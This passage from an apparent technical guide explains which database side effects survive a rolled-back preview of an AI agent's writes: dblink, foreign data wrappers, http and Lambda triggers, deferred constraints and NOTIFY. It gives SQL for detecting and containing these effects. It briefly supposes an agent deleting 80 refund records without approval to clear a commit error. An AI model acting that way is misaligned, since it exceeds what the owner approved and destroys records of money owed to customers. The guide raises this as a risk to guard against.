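The preview has already deleted order 17 and holds a lock on it. The UPDATE on the second connection waits for that lock, which the preview releases only when its transaction ends. But the preview is waiting for dblink to return, so neither can continue.

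PostgreSQL normally detects deadlocks by looking for sessions that are waiting for each other's locks, and cancels one of them. It can't detect a deadlock between the preview's session and the second connection's session, because the preview's session is waiting for a network reply rather than a lock. Without a timeout, both sessions wait until someone intervenes.

A statement timeout on the preview may end the wait, but some older versions of dblink can't be interrupted while they wait for a reply. A lock timeout on the role that the second connection uses is more reliable:

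```sql
ALTER ROLE shop_logger SET lock_timeout = '2s';
```

The UPDATE fails after two seconds, dblink passes the error back, and the whole preview fails. PostgreSQL 19 also logs long lock waits by default, which makes the cause easier to find.

Oracle does detect the deadlock and raises an error in the autonomous transaction. In both systems the approved deletion would fail in the same way, so the preview has at least revealed a bug in the trigger.

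### Foreign data wrappers

In PostgreSQL, a foreign data wrapper presents data from outside the database as a foreign table, which users can read and change with ordinary SQL. Whether a rollback undoes those changes depends on the wrapper.

PostgreSQL supplies a foreign data wrapper, postgres_fdw, for connecting to other PostgreSQL servers. If a trigger writes to another server through it, the preview's ROLLBACK undoes that write too. According to Postgres Pro's *postgres_fdw*, the wrapper opens a transaction on the remote server and commits or aborts it together with the local one. It handles savepoints (points inside a transaction to which a program can roll back) the same way. The documentation of *sw-postgres-mcp* is therefore wrong about postgres_fdw when it warns that ROLLBACK doesn't undo a trigger's writes through a foreign data wrapper to another database.

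Suppose the shop keeps its deletion log on a reporting server and reaches it through postgres_fdw:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
SELECT count(*) FROM remote_deletion_log;   -- 13200
SELECT server_name, used_in_xact
FROM postgres_fdw_get_connections();
-- reporting | t
ROLLBACK;
SELECT count(*) FROM remote_deletion_log;   -- 0
```

The rollback removes the log entries. The second query is useful because the per-transaction statistics leave out foreign tables. It shows that the preview used the reporting server, though the preview may only have read data there.

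The preview still affects the remote server. If it changes existing rows there, it locks them until the rollback, and other users of that server have to wait to change them. Any sequence numbers it uses there are not returned. If a trigger on the remote table writes through dblink, those writes survive the rollback. If the foreign table leads back to the shop's own database, the preview can end up waiting for its own locks, as with dblink.

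Remote counts are steadier than local ones, because postgres_fdw uses at least Repeatable Read on the remote server even if the local transaction uses Read Committed.

A successful preview is weak evidence that the commit will succeed. postgres_fdw doesn't support two-phase commit, a procedure in which all servers confirm that they can commit before any of them does. The approved write could therefore become permanent on the reporting server and then fail locally.

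Other wrappers may lack this safeguard. PostgreSQL passes each row change to the wrapper, but the wrapper's developer has to write the code that responds to a rollback. The wrapper for Oracle databases, oracle_fdw, rolls back its remote transaction. Multicorn, a framework for writing wrappers in Python, has a rollback method that does nothing until the developer fills it in.

Supabase's wrapper for the payment company Stripe presents Stripe's customer records as a table and turns a DELETE into a request to Stripe's web API. Stripe immediately deletes the customer and cancels any active subscriptions. A ROLLBACK in PostgreSQL can't undo either action, so an agent that previewed a deletion on that table would actually delete the customer.

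The warning in *sw-postgres-mcp* is therefore right about some wrappers but wrong about the most common one. An operator who believes it might give up on previews that would have worked. The warning also omits dblink, whose writes to another database survive a rollback. To test an unfamiliar wrapper, the operator can use it to insert a row into a disposable table, roll back, and check whether the row exists on the remote side.

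### What PostgreSQL 19 changes for read-only transactions

An agent's reading tools often use read-only transactions for safety. In PostgreSQL 18 and earlier, those transactions could still write to another server through postgres_fdw. Suppose a view on the reporting server calls a function that adds a row to a usage table whenever someone reads the view. If the agent reads the view through a foreign table, the function runs on the reporting server in a read-write transaction, even though the local transaction is read-only. When the tool commits the local transaction, the new row becomes permanent.

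PostgreSQL (2026) announced the release of version 19 on 19 November. In this version, a read-only transaction now passes its read-only status on to postgres_fdw sessions, so the remote server rejects the transaction's writes. PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* list this change under incompatibilities.

Developers disagreed about whether the old behaviour was a bug. In the discussion following Fujita (2025), in *pgsql*, several argued that the change came too late for version 18 and that some systems might depend on remote writes. Fujita withdrew the change and proposed it again for version 19. Fujita (2026), in *pgsql*, explains that older versions keep the old behaviour. On those versions, the operator can connect the reading role to a remote user who is only allowed to run SELECT.

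The new protection doesn't cover dblink, which Fujita suggests to people who still need to write from a read-only transaction. A login trigger, which runs when a session connects, can still write on the remote server.

Two months before the release, Fujii (2026), in *postgres_fdw*, reported five remaining problems with the change. Three occur when a transaction starts in read-write mode and then switches to read-only. For example, a trigger on the remote server that runs only at commit can still write. In another case, a query through a foreign table that leads back to the same database waits forever, because the remote transaction waits for the local one to finish and the local one waits for the query. A tool that only reads can avoid all three by starting its transactions with `BEGIN READ ONLY`.

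### Linked servers in SQL Server and remote tables in MySQL

A linked server is SQL Server's connection to another database. When a preview changes a table through a linked server, SQL Server normally turns the local transaction into a distributed transaction, which covers both servers. A ROLLBACK then undoes the changes on both. If the other system can't take part in a distributed transaction, the statement fails.

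Calls to stored procedures on a linked server are less predictable. An administrator can switch off the option "remote proc transaction promotion", and the procedure then runs outside the preview's transaction and commits independently. Some developers do this deliberately, with a linked server that leads back to the same database, to imitate Oracle's autonomous transactions. The following query shows which linked servers have the option switched off:

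```sql
SELECT name, is_remote_proc_transaction_promotion_enabled
FROM sys.servers WHERE is_linked = 1;
```

MySQL's FEDERATED storage engine also gives access to tables on another server, but it doesn't support transactions, so a rollback leaves the remote changes in place. The check for tables that don't use InnoDB finds FEDERATED tables as well.

### Finding code that opens a second connection

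In PostgreSQL, the quickest check is to look at the installed extensions in `pg_extension`. If there is no dblink, pg_background or foreign data wrapper, most of these routes are unavailable. The operator should also look for "untrusted" languages such as `plpython3u`, whose functions can open any connection.

If one of these is installed, the next step is to find the triggers that a deletion can set off. For the shop, that includes triggers on `order_items`, because the deletion cascades to that table:

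```sql
WITH RECURSIVE reached AS (
  SELECT 'orders'::regclass::oid AS rel
  UNION
  SELECT c.conrelid
  FROM pg_constraint c JOIN reached r ON c.confrelid = r.rel
  WHERE c.contype = 'f' AND c.confdeltype IN ('c', 'n', 'd')
)
SELECT t.tgrelid::regclass, t.tgname,
       p.prosrc ~* 'dblink|pg_background' AS second_connection
FROM reached r
JOIN pg_trigger t ON t.tgrelid = r.rel AND NOT t.tgisinternal
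JOIN pg_proc p ON p.oid = t.tgfoid;
-- orders | log_deletion | t
```

The first part follows foreign keys from `orders` to every table that a deletion can change. The second part lists the triggers on those tables and searches the source code of the trigger functions.

A trigger function may call another function that contains the dblink call, and PostgreSQL doesn't record which functions a PL/pgSQL function calls. It may also write to a table with triggers of its own. A search of all functions is therefore safer, although someone then has to work out which of the results the deletion can reach:

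```sql
SELECT oid::regprocedure FROM pg_proc
WHERE prosrc ~* 'dblink|pg_background';
```

A third query lists the foreign tables with their wrappers:

```sql
SELECT ft.ftrelid::regclass, s.srvname, w.fdwname
FROM pg_foreign_table ft
JOIN pg_foreign_server s ON s.oid = ft.ftserver
JOIN pg_foreign_data_wrapper w ON w.oid = s.srvfdw;
-- remote_deletion_log | reporting | postgres_fdw
```

The operator can then search the trigger functions for these tables' names. A foreign table can also be a partition of an ordinary table, so a plain DELETE may reach another server without any trigger.

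For Oracle, Morgan's Library notes that only a routine's source code reveals whether it is autonomous, so the operator has to search the source for the pragma:

```sql
SELECT owner, type, name, line
FROM dba_source
WHERE regexp_like(text, 'autonomous_transaction', 'i');
```

Oracle's `DBA_DEPENDENCIES` view also records which routines call each other, so a call from a trigger is easier to trace than in PostgreSQL.

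All of these searches look for words in source code, so they miss SQL that a function assembles at run time. For example, a trigger function could read its command from a table:

```sql
EXECUTE (SELECT command FROM hooks WHERE event = 'delete');
```

If a call to `dblink_exec` is stored in the table, the word "dblink" doesn't appear in the function. The searches also don't work on functions written in C or Oracle code that a vendor has obfuscated. They cover only the local server, so they miss a dblink call in a trigger on the reporting server.

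A test run can find many of these cases. The operator runs the preview on a copy of the database that nobody else is using, rolls back, and compares every table with its contents before the preview. Any changed row came from a write that escaped the rollback. But the copy contains the original's server definitions and connection strings, so a trigger on the copy could write to the live database. The operator should block the copy's network access to other servers before the test, and treat a failed connection attempt as a finding too.

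## Triggers and functions that act outside the database

A trigger can do something irreversible without opening a second database connection. It can send a web request, write a file or start a program, and a rollback undoes none of these. Suppose the shop emails customers when it cancels an order. Debian's *PostgreSQL HTTP Client*, the manual of an extension called http, gives triggers that call a web service as the extension's purpose, so the shop's developer uses it to reach a mail service:

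```sql
CREATE FUNCTION mail_cancellation() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  PERFORM http_post('https://mail.example.com/send',
    json_build_object('customer', OLD.customer_id,
      'text', 'We have cancelled your order.')::text,
    'application/json');
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;

CREATE TRIGGER mail_on_cancel AFTER UPDATE OF status ON orders
FOR EACH ROW WHEN (NEW.status = 'cancelled')
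EXECUTE FUNCTION mail_cancellation();

CREATE TRIGGER mail_on_delete AFTER DELETE ON orders
FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION mail_cancellation();
```

The second trigger dates from a time when employees cancelled an order by deleting it. An agent now previews the cancellation of a single order:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = 305;
-- UPDATE 1
ROLLBACK;
```

PostgreSQL changes the row and fires `mail_on_cancel`. The trigger function calls `http_post`, and the mail service sends the email. PostgreSQL reports `UPDATE 1` only after that. The rollback restores the order's old status, but the customer has an email about a cancellation that never happened.

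Cloud providers suggest uses similar to this example. In April 2021, AWS announced that its hosted PostgreSQL service, RDS, could call Lambda functions, which are small programs that Amazon runs on demand (AWS, 2021). AWS gave the example of a function that emails customers whenever their address in the database changes.

### Three emails for every cancelled order

The deletion of the 13,200 cancelled orders fires `mail_on_delete` once per order. If the first plan token expires and the owner needs a second preview, a tool without a time limit sends these emails:

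| Step | Emails sent |
|---|---|
| First preview, rolled back | 13,200 |
| Second preview, rolled back | 13,200 |
| Approved deletion, committed | 13,200 |
| Total | 39,600 |

As with sequence numbers, a row limit takes effect too late, because *sw-postgres-mcp* would refuse the deletion only after the emails had gone out. Its documentation advises operators to treat a preview on such a table "as side-effecting, not as free".

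The tool's 10-second statement timeout helps more. In a Supabase test, ten web requests sent from PostgreSQL with the http extension took about 3.5 seconds. At that speed the shop's deletion would take 77 minutes, and the timeout would stop it after about 28 emails. But the agent would see only an error and might try again. PostgreSQL would probably process the orders in the same sequence, so the same 28 customers would get another email with each attempt.

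Without a timeout, the preview would keep its locks on the orders for all 77 minutes. Pigsty's *http* warns about this and adds that, by default, any request that takes more than five seconds raises an SQL error. One slow reply near the end would make the whole preview fail after thousands of emails had been sent.

### Immediate and queued effects

The http extension sends its request while the statement is still running. Other facilities store the request inside the transaction and act on it only after the commit, so a rollback removes it before anything happens.

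| Facility | System | Effect of a rolled-back preview |
|---|---|---|
| http extension | PostgreSQL | The request goes out |
| Functions in untrusted languages such as `plpython3u` | PostgreSQL | Files, programs and requests are all possible |
| `aws_lambda.invoke` | PostgreSQL on Amazon RDS | The Lambda function runs |
| `lambda_async` | Aurora MySQL | The Lambda function runs |
| UTL_HTTP and UTL_FILE | Oracle | The request goes out, or the file changes |
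| pg_net | PostgreSQL | Nothing leaves the database |
| Database Mail | SQL Server | Nothing leaves the database |
| Advanced Queuing with default settings | Oracle | Nothing leaves the database |

PostgreSQL and Oracle appear in both groups, so an operator can't tell from the brand of database whether a preview is safe.

Supabase's *pg_net* describes an extension that stores each web request as a row in a table, `net.http_request_queue`. A background worker starts the requests once the transaction commits. If the shop's function called `net.http_post`, the preview would send nothing and could also show the owner what the real deletion would send:

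```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
SELECT url, count(*) FROM net.http_request_queue GROUP BY url;
-- https://mail.example.com/send | 13200
ROLLBACK;
```

The owner would learn that the cleanup would email customers about orders the shop cancelled long ago. She would almost certainly stop it, but she would have had no reason to if the preview had reported only deleted rows. The tool should leave the `headers` column out of its report, because request headers often contain an access key.

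After an approved deletion, pg_net would need about 66 seconds to send the emails at its normal maximum of 200 requests a second. A crash before it finished would erase its queue, and some customers might never get their emails.

A SQL Server trigger can send email by calling Database Mail's `sp_send_dbmail` procedure, which puts the email in a queue instead of sending it immediately, according to Microsoft's *Database Mail*. The queue uses Service Broker, SQL Server's messaging system, which sends nothing before the commit and discards the message on a rollback, as Microsoft's *Transactional Messaging* explains. Microsoft's *sp_send_dbmail (Transact-SQL)* confirms that the outcome of a call inside an open transaction depends on how the user ends that transaction. A SQL Server trigger always runs inside a transaction, so the shop's preview would send no emails.

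Achilleas, a user of the monitoring tool SQL Monitor, asked in *exec msdb.dbo.sp_send_dbmail* why an email arrived when he ran the procedure directly but not when SQL Monitor ran it. SQL Monitor runs such scripts in a transaction and then rolls it back.

The rollback does not cover one Database Mail option, which adds a query's result to an email, because SQL Server runs that query in a separate session. If the query changes data, the change can become permanent. If it reads the orders during the preview, it may wait for the preview's locks while the preview waits for the query.

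SQL Mail was riskier than its successor, Database Mail. According to SQLServerCentral, a failed connection to the mail server returned an error to the trigger and rolled back the user's update, which implies that SQL Mail contacted the server while the trigger was running.

### Asynchronous calls that a rollback can't stop

Many facilities are described as asynchronous, which means only that the caller doesn't wait for the result. AWS's *PostgreSQL Lambda functions* shows that `aws_lambda.invoke` waits by default. In asynchronous mode it returns sooner, but AWS has already received the request and will run the function even if the transaction is rolled back.

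The same applies to `lambda_async` in Aurora MySQL, AWS's MySQL-compatible database. AWS's *Invoking a Lambda function with an Aurora MySQL native function* notes that MySQL runs a trigger once for every changed row, so the shop's preview would call Lambda 13,200 times. A trigger that runs before the change can have an effect even if the statement fails. Pachot demonstrates one that calls a Lambda function before MySQL updates the row. If the update then violated a foreign key constraint, MySQL would return an error, but the Lambda function would still run.

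A queue helps only if its entries are written in the preview's transaction. Redgate's *Combining Amazon Aurora, Lambda, and SQS to go Beyond the Native Capabilities* uses `lambda_async` to put messages in Amazon SQS, a queue service outside the database. Rolling back a preview would leave all 13,200 messages in the queue, and the program reading it couldn't distinguish them from real ones.

In Sybase, an older relational database, developers can choose whether rolling back a transaction also cancels the messages it sends. With `set transactional messaging none`, a message goes out even if the transaction rolls back. In the default mode, `simple`, it goes out only if the transaction commits. A preview tool would have to check this setting before its users could rely on a rollback to stop messages.

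### Why a SELECT can send an email

PostgreSQL runs any function that appears in a query, so `SELECT http_get(...)` sends a web request. AWS's *PostgreSQL Lambda examples* call Lambda functions with `SELECT * FROM aws_lambda.invoke(...)`. A role that may only read tables can run `http_get` unless the operator has revoked its permission to execute the function. The same role can run `aws_lambda.invoke` only if an administrator has granted it access to the `aws_lambda` schema.

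Each PostgreSQL function has a volatility label. PostgreSQL's *Function Volatility Categories* describes this label as only a promise to the optimizer, the part of PostgreSQL that plans queries, so it may be unreliable as a quick check of what a function does. VOLATILE, the default, allows a function to do anything. A STABLE or IMMUTABLE function is supposed not to modify the database, and an IMMUTABLE function is also supposed to always give the same result for the same arguments.

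PostgreSQL enforces the promise by rejecting any SQL command except SELECT in a function labelled STABLE or IMMUTABLE. The manual admits that this is "not a completely bulletproof test", because the function can still call a VOLATILE one. That edition of the manual is old, but a newer one, which begriffs open source's *Function Volatility Categories* reproduces, has the same caveat. For functions that act outside the database, the check hardly helps at all, because the outside call is itself a SELECT:

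```sql
CREATE FUNCTION mail_status(order_id bigint) RETURNS int
LANGUAGE sql IMMUTABLE AS $$
  SELECT status FROM http_get(
    'https://mail.example.com/send?order=' || order_id)
$$;

EXPLAIN SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = mail_status(305);
```

Wrongly labeling the email-sending function IMMUTABLE makes it more dangerous. The optimizer may compute an IMMUTABLE function with fixed arguments while it plans the query, so here plain EXPLAIN sends the email. Tools that preview with EXPLAIN alone can therefore have side effects, including the `explain_plan` tool that *sw-postgres-mcp* recommends as a "side-effect-free pre-check".

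A read-only transaction is a better test of whether a function changes data. PostgREST, a program that turns a PostgreSQL database into a web API, runs functions labelled STABLE or IMMUTABLE in read-only transactions, so a mislabelled function that writes to a table fails. Read-only transactions also block pg_net, which has to write to its queue, but they don't block `http_get` or `aws_lambda.invoke`, because those functions don't change any table. The operator should therefore run the agent's reading tools in read-only transactions and also revoke the default permission that lets every PostgreSQL role execute the http extension's functions. The role those tools use should have no access to the `aws_lambda` schema.

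### Switching triggers off for the preview

The most obvious defence is to run the preview without triggers. PostgreSQL has a setting for this, intended for replication:

```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL session_replication_role = replica;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
-- DELETE 13200
SELECT count(*) FROM order_items;
-- 96000
ROLLBACK;
```

The setting stops the emails, but it also makes the preview wrong because it disables the internal triggers that enforce foreign keys. The cascade doesn't run, so all 96,000 order items seem to survive. A preview of deleting a customer with open orders would succeed, although the real deletion would fail. Changing the setting also normally requires superuser rights, which the role that runs an agent's SQL should never have.

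It is safer to disable the one trigger by name:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders DISABLE TRIGGER mail_on_delete;
```

Disabling the trigger inside the preview transaction leaves the cascade intact, and the rollback turns the trigger back on. The role still has to own the table, and nobody else can change any order until the preview ends. If the trigger also returned goods to stock, the preview would not show that change. MySQL has no command to disable a trigger, and dropping one would commit the open transaction.

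### A flag that functions check

The shop's developer can instead make the function behave differently during a preview. The tool runs `SET LOCAL shop.preview = 'on'` after BEGIN, and the function starts with a check:

```sql
IF current_setting('shop.preview', true) = 'on' THEN
  INSERT INTO preview_emails (customer_id)
  VALUES (OLD.customer_id);
  RETURN NULL;
END IF;
```

The tool can read `preview_emails` before the rollback and report 13,200 emails. This doesn't require high privileges, and the cascade and all other triggers run normally.

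However, every function with an outside effect needs this check, including functions added later. If an email function lacks it, a preview that calls the function will send real emails. The developer may not be able to add the check to functions supplied by a vendor. The tool must also use SET LOCAL, because a plain SET before BEGIN would stay on the connection after the rollback, and the approved change could then send no emails.

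### Blocking outbound traffic

A firewall around the database server blocks web requests from any function, even one nobody knew about. But it blocks them for real cancellations as well as previews, because both run on the same server. If the live shop depends on the emails these requests send, the operator can block the requests only on a copy of the server.

The http extension offers a way to block a single connection. Its settings include the address of a proxy, an intermediate server for web requests, and apply until the connection closes. The tool can enter an address where nothing is listening:

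```sql
SELECT http_set_curlopt('CURLOPT_PROXY', 'http://127.0.0.1:9');
```

The first email then fails and the error stops the preview, so no customer gets an email. The owner doesn't see the effect of the deletion, but she learns that it contacts another system. The tool must close this connection before running the approved deletion, or the deletion will fail too. The method doesn't cover Lambda calls or Python functions, and blocking network access doesn't prevent a function from deleting a file on the database server.

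### Moving the effect into an outbox

An outbox is a table in which the database records messages for another program to send later. The shop's trigger function would write a row to it and leave the sending to that program:

```sql
CREATE TABLE outbox (
  id          bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id bigint NOT NULL,
  message     text NOT NULL,
  sent_at     timestamptz
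);

-- in mail_cancellation(), replacing the call to http_post:
INSERT INTO outbox (customer_id, message)
VALUES (OLD.customer_id, 'We have cancelled your order.');
```

A separate worker program regularly looks for rows without a `sent_at` time, sends the emails and fills in the time. It never reads the rows from a preview, because they are rolled back without being committed. The preview's session can read them, and the per-transaction statistics show 13,200 insertions into `outbox`. Pigsty recommends using an outbox with an external worker rather than making calls from a trigger. An ordinary table also survives a crash, unlike pg_net's queue.

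The worker can be simple. Crunchy Data, a PostgreSQL software company, shows a procedure that processes a queue of web requests for the coordinates of addresses. A scheduler starts the procedure every 15 seconds, but waits if the previous run hasn't finished.

The outbox also fixes a fault unrelated to previews. Debian's manual suggests using a trigger to make another service refresh itself from the database. If the trigger calls the service immediately, the service reads the old data, because the transaction hasn't committed yet. With an outbox, a worker calls the service after the commit, so it reads the new data.

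An outbox requires rewriting the triggers and running a separate worker program, and it delays emails by a few seconds. If the worker crashes after sending an email but before recording the time, it sends the email again, so it should include the row's `id` to let the mail service recognise duplicates. On MySQL or SQL Server, the worker must not use Read Uncommitted, or it could read a preview's rows before the rollback and send their emails. An outbox can't replace a call whose answer the trigger needs, such as asking a payment company whether an order still has an open refund.

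### Refusing the preview

Until someone has rewritten the triggers, the tool can refuse to preview changes to tables that have them. The search for triggers that open a second connection works here too, with a wider set of terms:

```sql
SELECT p.oid::regprocedure, l.lanname
FROM pg_proc p JOIN pg_language l ON l.oid = p.prolang
WHERE (NOT l.lanpltrusted AND l.lanname NOT IN ('internal', 'c'))
   OR p.prosrc ~* '\mhttp|aws_lambda|to\s+program';
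```

The query finds functions in untrusted languages and functions that mention web requests, Lambda or COPY ... TO PROGRAM, which runs a program on the server. It also finds harmless functions, including those that use pg_net, so someone has to read the results.

Database permissions can enforce the refusal. A PostgreSQL trigger function normally runs with the rights of the role that changed the row. If the preview's role lacks permission to execute `http_post`, the deletion fails at the first order, before any email goes out. This doesn't work if the developer declared the trigger function SECURITY DEFINER, which makes it run with its owner's rights. According to AWS, calling Lambda from Aurora MySQL version 2 requires a privilege that the administrator can revoke. But MySQL runs a trigger with the rights of the account that defined it, so revoking the privilege from the preview's account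 probably wouldn't stop the calls.

Refusing to preview writes that set off actions outside the database leaves the owner without a preview for the tables where a mistake reaches customers. She can instead run the preview on a copy of the database without internet access, with a small test program in place of the mail service. The program accepts every request but sends nothing, and it counts the emails the write would have sent, 13,200 in this case.

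## Effects that appear only at commit

PostgreSQL does part of a transaction's work only when the transaction commits, so a preview that always rolls back never performs that work or shows its effects. The owner may then approve a deletion that fails at commit, or one that succeeds but causes changes the preview didn't show.

The comments in PostgreSQL's source code give the order of work during a COMMIT:

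1. Run the triggers and constraint checks that the transaction has postponed.
2. Empty or drop temporary tables whose definition asks for this at commit.
3. Put the transaction's notifications for other programs in a queue.
4. Under Serializable, the strictest isolation level, check for conflicts with other transactions.
5. Record the commit on disk, which makes the changes permanent.
6. Release the locks and signal the programs that are waiting for notifications.

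An error in the first four steps cancels the whole transaction. A ROLLBACK skips the first five steps and only discards the changes and releases the locks.

### A foreign key that PostgreSQL checks late

A deferred constraint is a rule that the database checks at commit instead of after each statement. Suppose the shop records open refunds in a table of their own. A nightly import sometimes loads a refund before the order it belongs to, so the developer deferred the foreign key:

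```sql
CREATE TABLE refunds (
  id       bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
  order_id bigint NOT NULL REFERENCES orders (id)
           DEFERRABLE INITIALLY DEFERRED,
  amount   numeric NOT NULL
);
```

Eighty of the cancelled orders still have an open refund. The preview of the deletion runs without an error, but the real deletion fails:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
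-- DELETE 13200
ROLLBACK;

-- after approval:
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
-- DELETE 13200
COMMIT;
-- ERROR:  update or delete on table "orders" violates foreign key
--         constraint "refunds_order_id_fkey" on table "refunds"
```

The failed COMMIT leaves all 60,000 orders in place. But the owner has approved the deletion without learning about the refunds, and the obvious way for the agent to resolve the error is to delete the 80 refunds. By default, *sw-postgres-mcp* allows deletions of up to 100 rows without human approval, so the shop could lose its record of what it owes these customers before anyone reviews the deletion.

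A tool must also read the server's response to COMMIT. If an earlier statement in the transaction failed, PostgreSQL treats the COMMIT as a rollback and returns `ROLLBACK` without raising a new error. A tool that checks only for an error from COMMIT would tell the owner that the deletion succeeded.

### Forcing the check before the rollback

The repair is one more command. PostgreSQL's *SET CONSTRAINTS* explains that switching a constraint from deferred to immediate also applies to changes the transaction has already made. The preview can therefore run the postponed checks just before it rolls back:

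```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
-- DELETE 13200
SAVEPOINT measured;
SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE;
-- ERROR:  update or delete on table "orders" violates foreign key
--         constraint "refunds_order_id_fkey" on table "refunds"
ROLLBACK TO measured;
SELECT count(*) FROM refunds r
WHERE NOT EXISTS
  (SELECT 1 FROM orders o WHERE o.id = r.order_id);
-- 80
ROLLBACK;
```

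The savepoint is optional, but it is useful because PostgreSQL's error identifies only one order that still has a refund. After the error, the tool can roll back to the savepoint, keep querying the transaction, and count all the refunds affected. It can then report that "80 of these orders have an open refund", which is much more informative to the owner than a constraint name.

The tool has to run the command after the agent's last statement. If it ran the command first, PostgreSQL would check the foreign key after every statement, and a correct script that deletes the orders and then their refunds would fail in the preview even though it would commit.

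In PostgreSQL, developers can defer unique constraints, primary keys, foreign keys and exclusion constraints (which forbid, for example, two overlapping bookings of the same room). PostgreSQL always checks NOT NULL and CHECK constraints immediately, so an ordinary preview reveals those errors. It also never postpones a cascade, even if the foreign key is deferred, so the 21,120 order items disappear when the DELETE runs. For a foreign key, only the check that references are still valid can wait until the commit.

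### Deferred triggers

PostgreSQL can postpone triggers as well. A constraint trigger normally enforces a rule that is too complicated for an ordinary constraint, but its function can do anything a trigger function can. Suppose the shop uses one to return goods to stock:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION return_to_stock() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  UPDATE stock SET quantity = quantity + 1
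  WHERE product = OLD.product;
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;

CREATE CONSTRAINT TRIGGER restock AFTER DELETE ON order_items
DEFERRABLE INITIALLY DEFERRED
FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION return_to_stock();
```

In a plain preview this trigger never runs, and the per-transaction statistics show changes only in `orders` and `order_items`. As PostgreSQL's *CREATE TRIGGER* confirms, SET CONSTRAINTS also fires pending constraint triggers. Suppose the owner has settled the refunds, so that the command succeeds. The statistics then have a third line:

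```sql
SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE;
SELECT relname, n_tup_ins, n_tup_upd, n_tup_del
FROM pg_stat_xact_user_tables
WHERE n_tup_ins + n_tup_upd + n_tup_del > 0;
-- orders      | 0 |     0 | 13200
-- order_items | 0 |     0 | 21120
-- stock       | 0 | 21120 |     0
```

The shop put these goods back on the shelf when the customers cancelled. The deletion would add all 21,120 items to the stock figures a second time, so the website would offer goods the shop doesn't have.

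Running the triggers has a cost. If a deferred trigger calls a mail service directly, a plain preview sends nothing, but a preview with SET CONSTRAINTS sends every email. The tool should therefore list the deferrable constraints and triggers first, and someone should read the trigger functions:

```sql
SELECT conrelid::regclass, conname, contype
FROM pg_constraint WHERE condeferrable;
-- refunds     | refunds_order_id_fkey | f
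-- order_items | restock               | t
```

The letter `f` marks a foreign key and `t` marks a constraint trigger. The query also finds constraints that PostgreSQL normally checks immediately but that the agent's script could defer with `SET CONSTRAINTS`.

Some tools switch to a more powerful role to count rows that the agent's role can't see. They should switch back before running SET CONSTRAINTS. As Lane explains in *Ensure that AFTER triggers run as the instigating user*, older versions of PostgreSQL ran a deferred trigger under whatever role was active at commit. The fix makes the trigger run under the role that changed the row.

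### Deferrable constraints in other databases

| System | What it can defer | How a preview can check it |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Unique, primary key, foreign key and exclusion constraints, constraint triggers | `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` |
| Oracle | Most constraints, including CHECK and NOT NULL | `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` |
| SQLite | Foreign keys | `PRAGMA foreign_key_check`, which lists the offending rows |
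| MySQL with the NDB cluster engine | Foreign keys declared NO ACTION | A query for rows without a parent |
| MySQL with InnoDB, SQL Server | Nothing | No extra check needed |

Databases built on PostgreSQL usually behave like it. EDB's *SET CONSTRAINTS v14*, for example, describes the same retroactive check for EDB's commercial server. SET CONSTRAINTS matters more in Oracle than in PostgreSQL because Oracle lets developers defer even a simple rule such as "the amount must be positive".

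### Conflicts with transactions that don't exist yet

SET CONSTRAINTS doesn't cover the conflict check under the Serializable isolation level, which guarantees the same result as if the transactions had run one after another. PostgreSQL enforces this by cancelling a transaction that would break the guarantee.

Suppose the shop keeps a table named `holds`, which lists customers in a legal dispute. The agent's DELETE spares their orders:

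```sql
DELETE FROM orders o
WHERE status = 'cancelled' AND NOT EXISTS
  (SELECT 1 FROM holds h WHERE h.customer_id = o.customer_id);
```

While the deletion runs, an employee's program looks up a customer, finds a cancelled order and adds a hold to preserve it. Neither transaction's changes are visible to the other. If both committed, the shop would have a hold on an order that no longer exists. Running them one after the other could never produce this result, because either the hold would have saved the order or the program would have found no order to hold. If both transactions use Serializable and the employee's commits first, PostgreSQL cancels the deletion, possibly only when the tool sends COMMIT.

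A preview can't predict this failure, because the employee's transaction may not start until an hour after the preview. PostgreSQL also ignores rolled-back transactions and those at weaker isolation levels when it checks for such conflicts. The tool should expect the failure (error code 40001) and rerun the whole transaction when it happens. It doesn't need to ask the owner again as long as the statement still affects the rows she approved.

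Clustered MySQL databases run a similar check on every write. Galera Cluster and MySQL's own Group Replication keep copies of the data on several servers. A transaction first runs on one server. At commit, that server sends the others a list of the changed rows, and all of them check whether another transaction changed any of those rows first, a step called certification.

Row locks don't prevent these conflicts, since they exist only on the server where the transaction runs. If the tool deletes order 17 on one server, an employee connected to another server can reopen it without waiting, and whichever transaction reaches certification second fails. Galera reports this as a deadlock, so an agent might look for a blocked session on its own server and find none. Sending all writes to one server avoids most certification failures, because ordinary locks then apply to all of them.

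Group Replication also has a limit that depends only on the statement. By default, it rolls back any transaction whose recorded changes exceed 150 megabytes. The shop's deletion is far smaller, but a deletion of several million rows could preview without error and then fail at every attempt to commit.

### NOTIFY sends nothing during a preview

PostgreSQL's NOTIFY command sends a short message to every program that has subscribed to a named channel with LISTEN. Triggers often use it to announce changes:

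```sql
CREATE FUNCTION announce_deletion() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  PERFORM pg_notify('order_deleted', OLD.id::text);
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;
```

The documentation of *sw-postgres-mcp* lists calls to external services and NOTIFY as trigger effects that a rollback doesn't undo, but it is wrong about NOTIFY. According to PostgreSQL's *NOTIFY*, the server delivers notifications only if the transaction commits. A preview of the shop's deletion calls `pg_notify` 13,200 times, and the rollback discards every message.

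The error draws the operator's attention to the wrong danger. He may refuse previews on a table whose triggers are harmless, yet overlook what the listening programs do after the real commit. If one of them rebuilds a customer's account page for each deleted order, the website has 13,200 pages to rebuild as soon as the owner approves. If another tells a delivery company to stop each parcel, it sends 13,200 requests.

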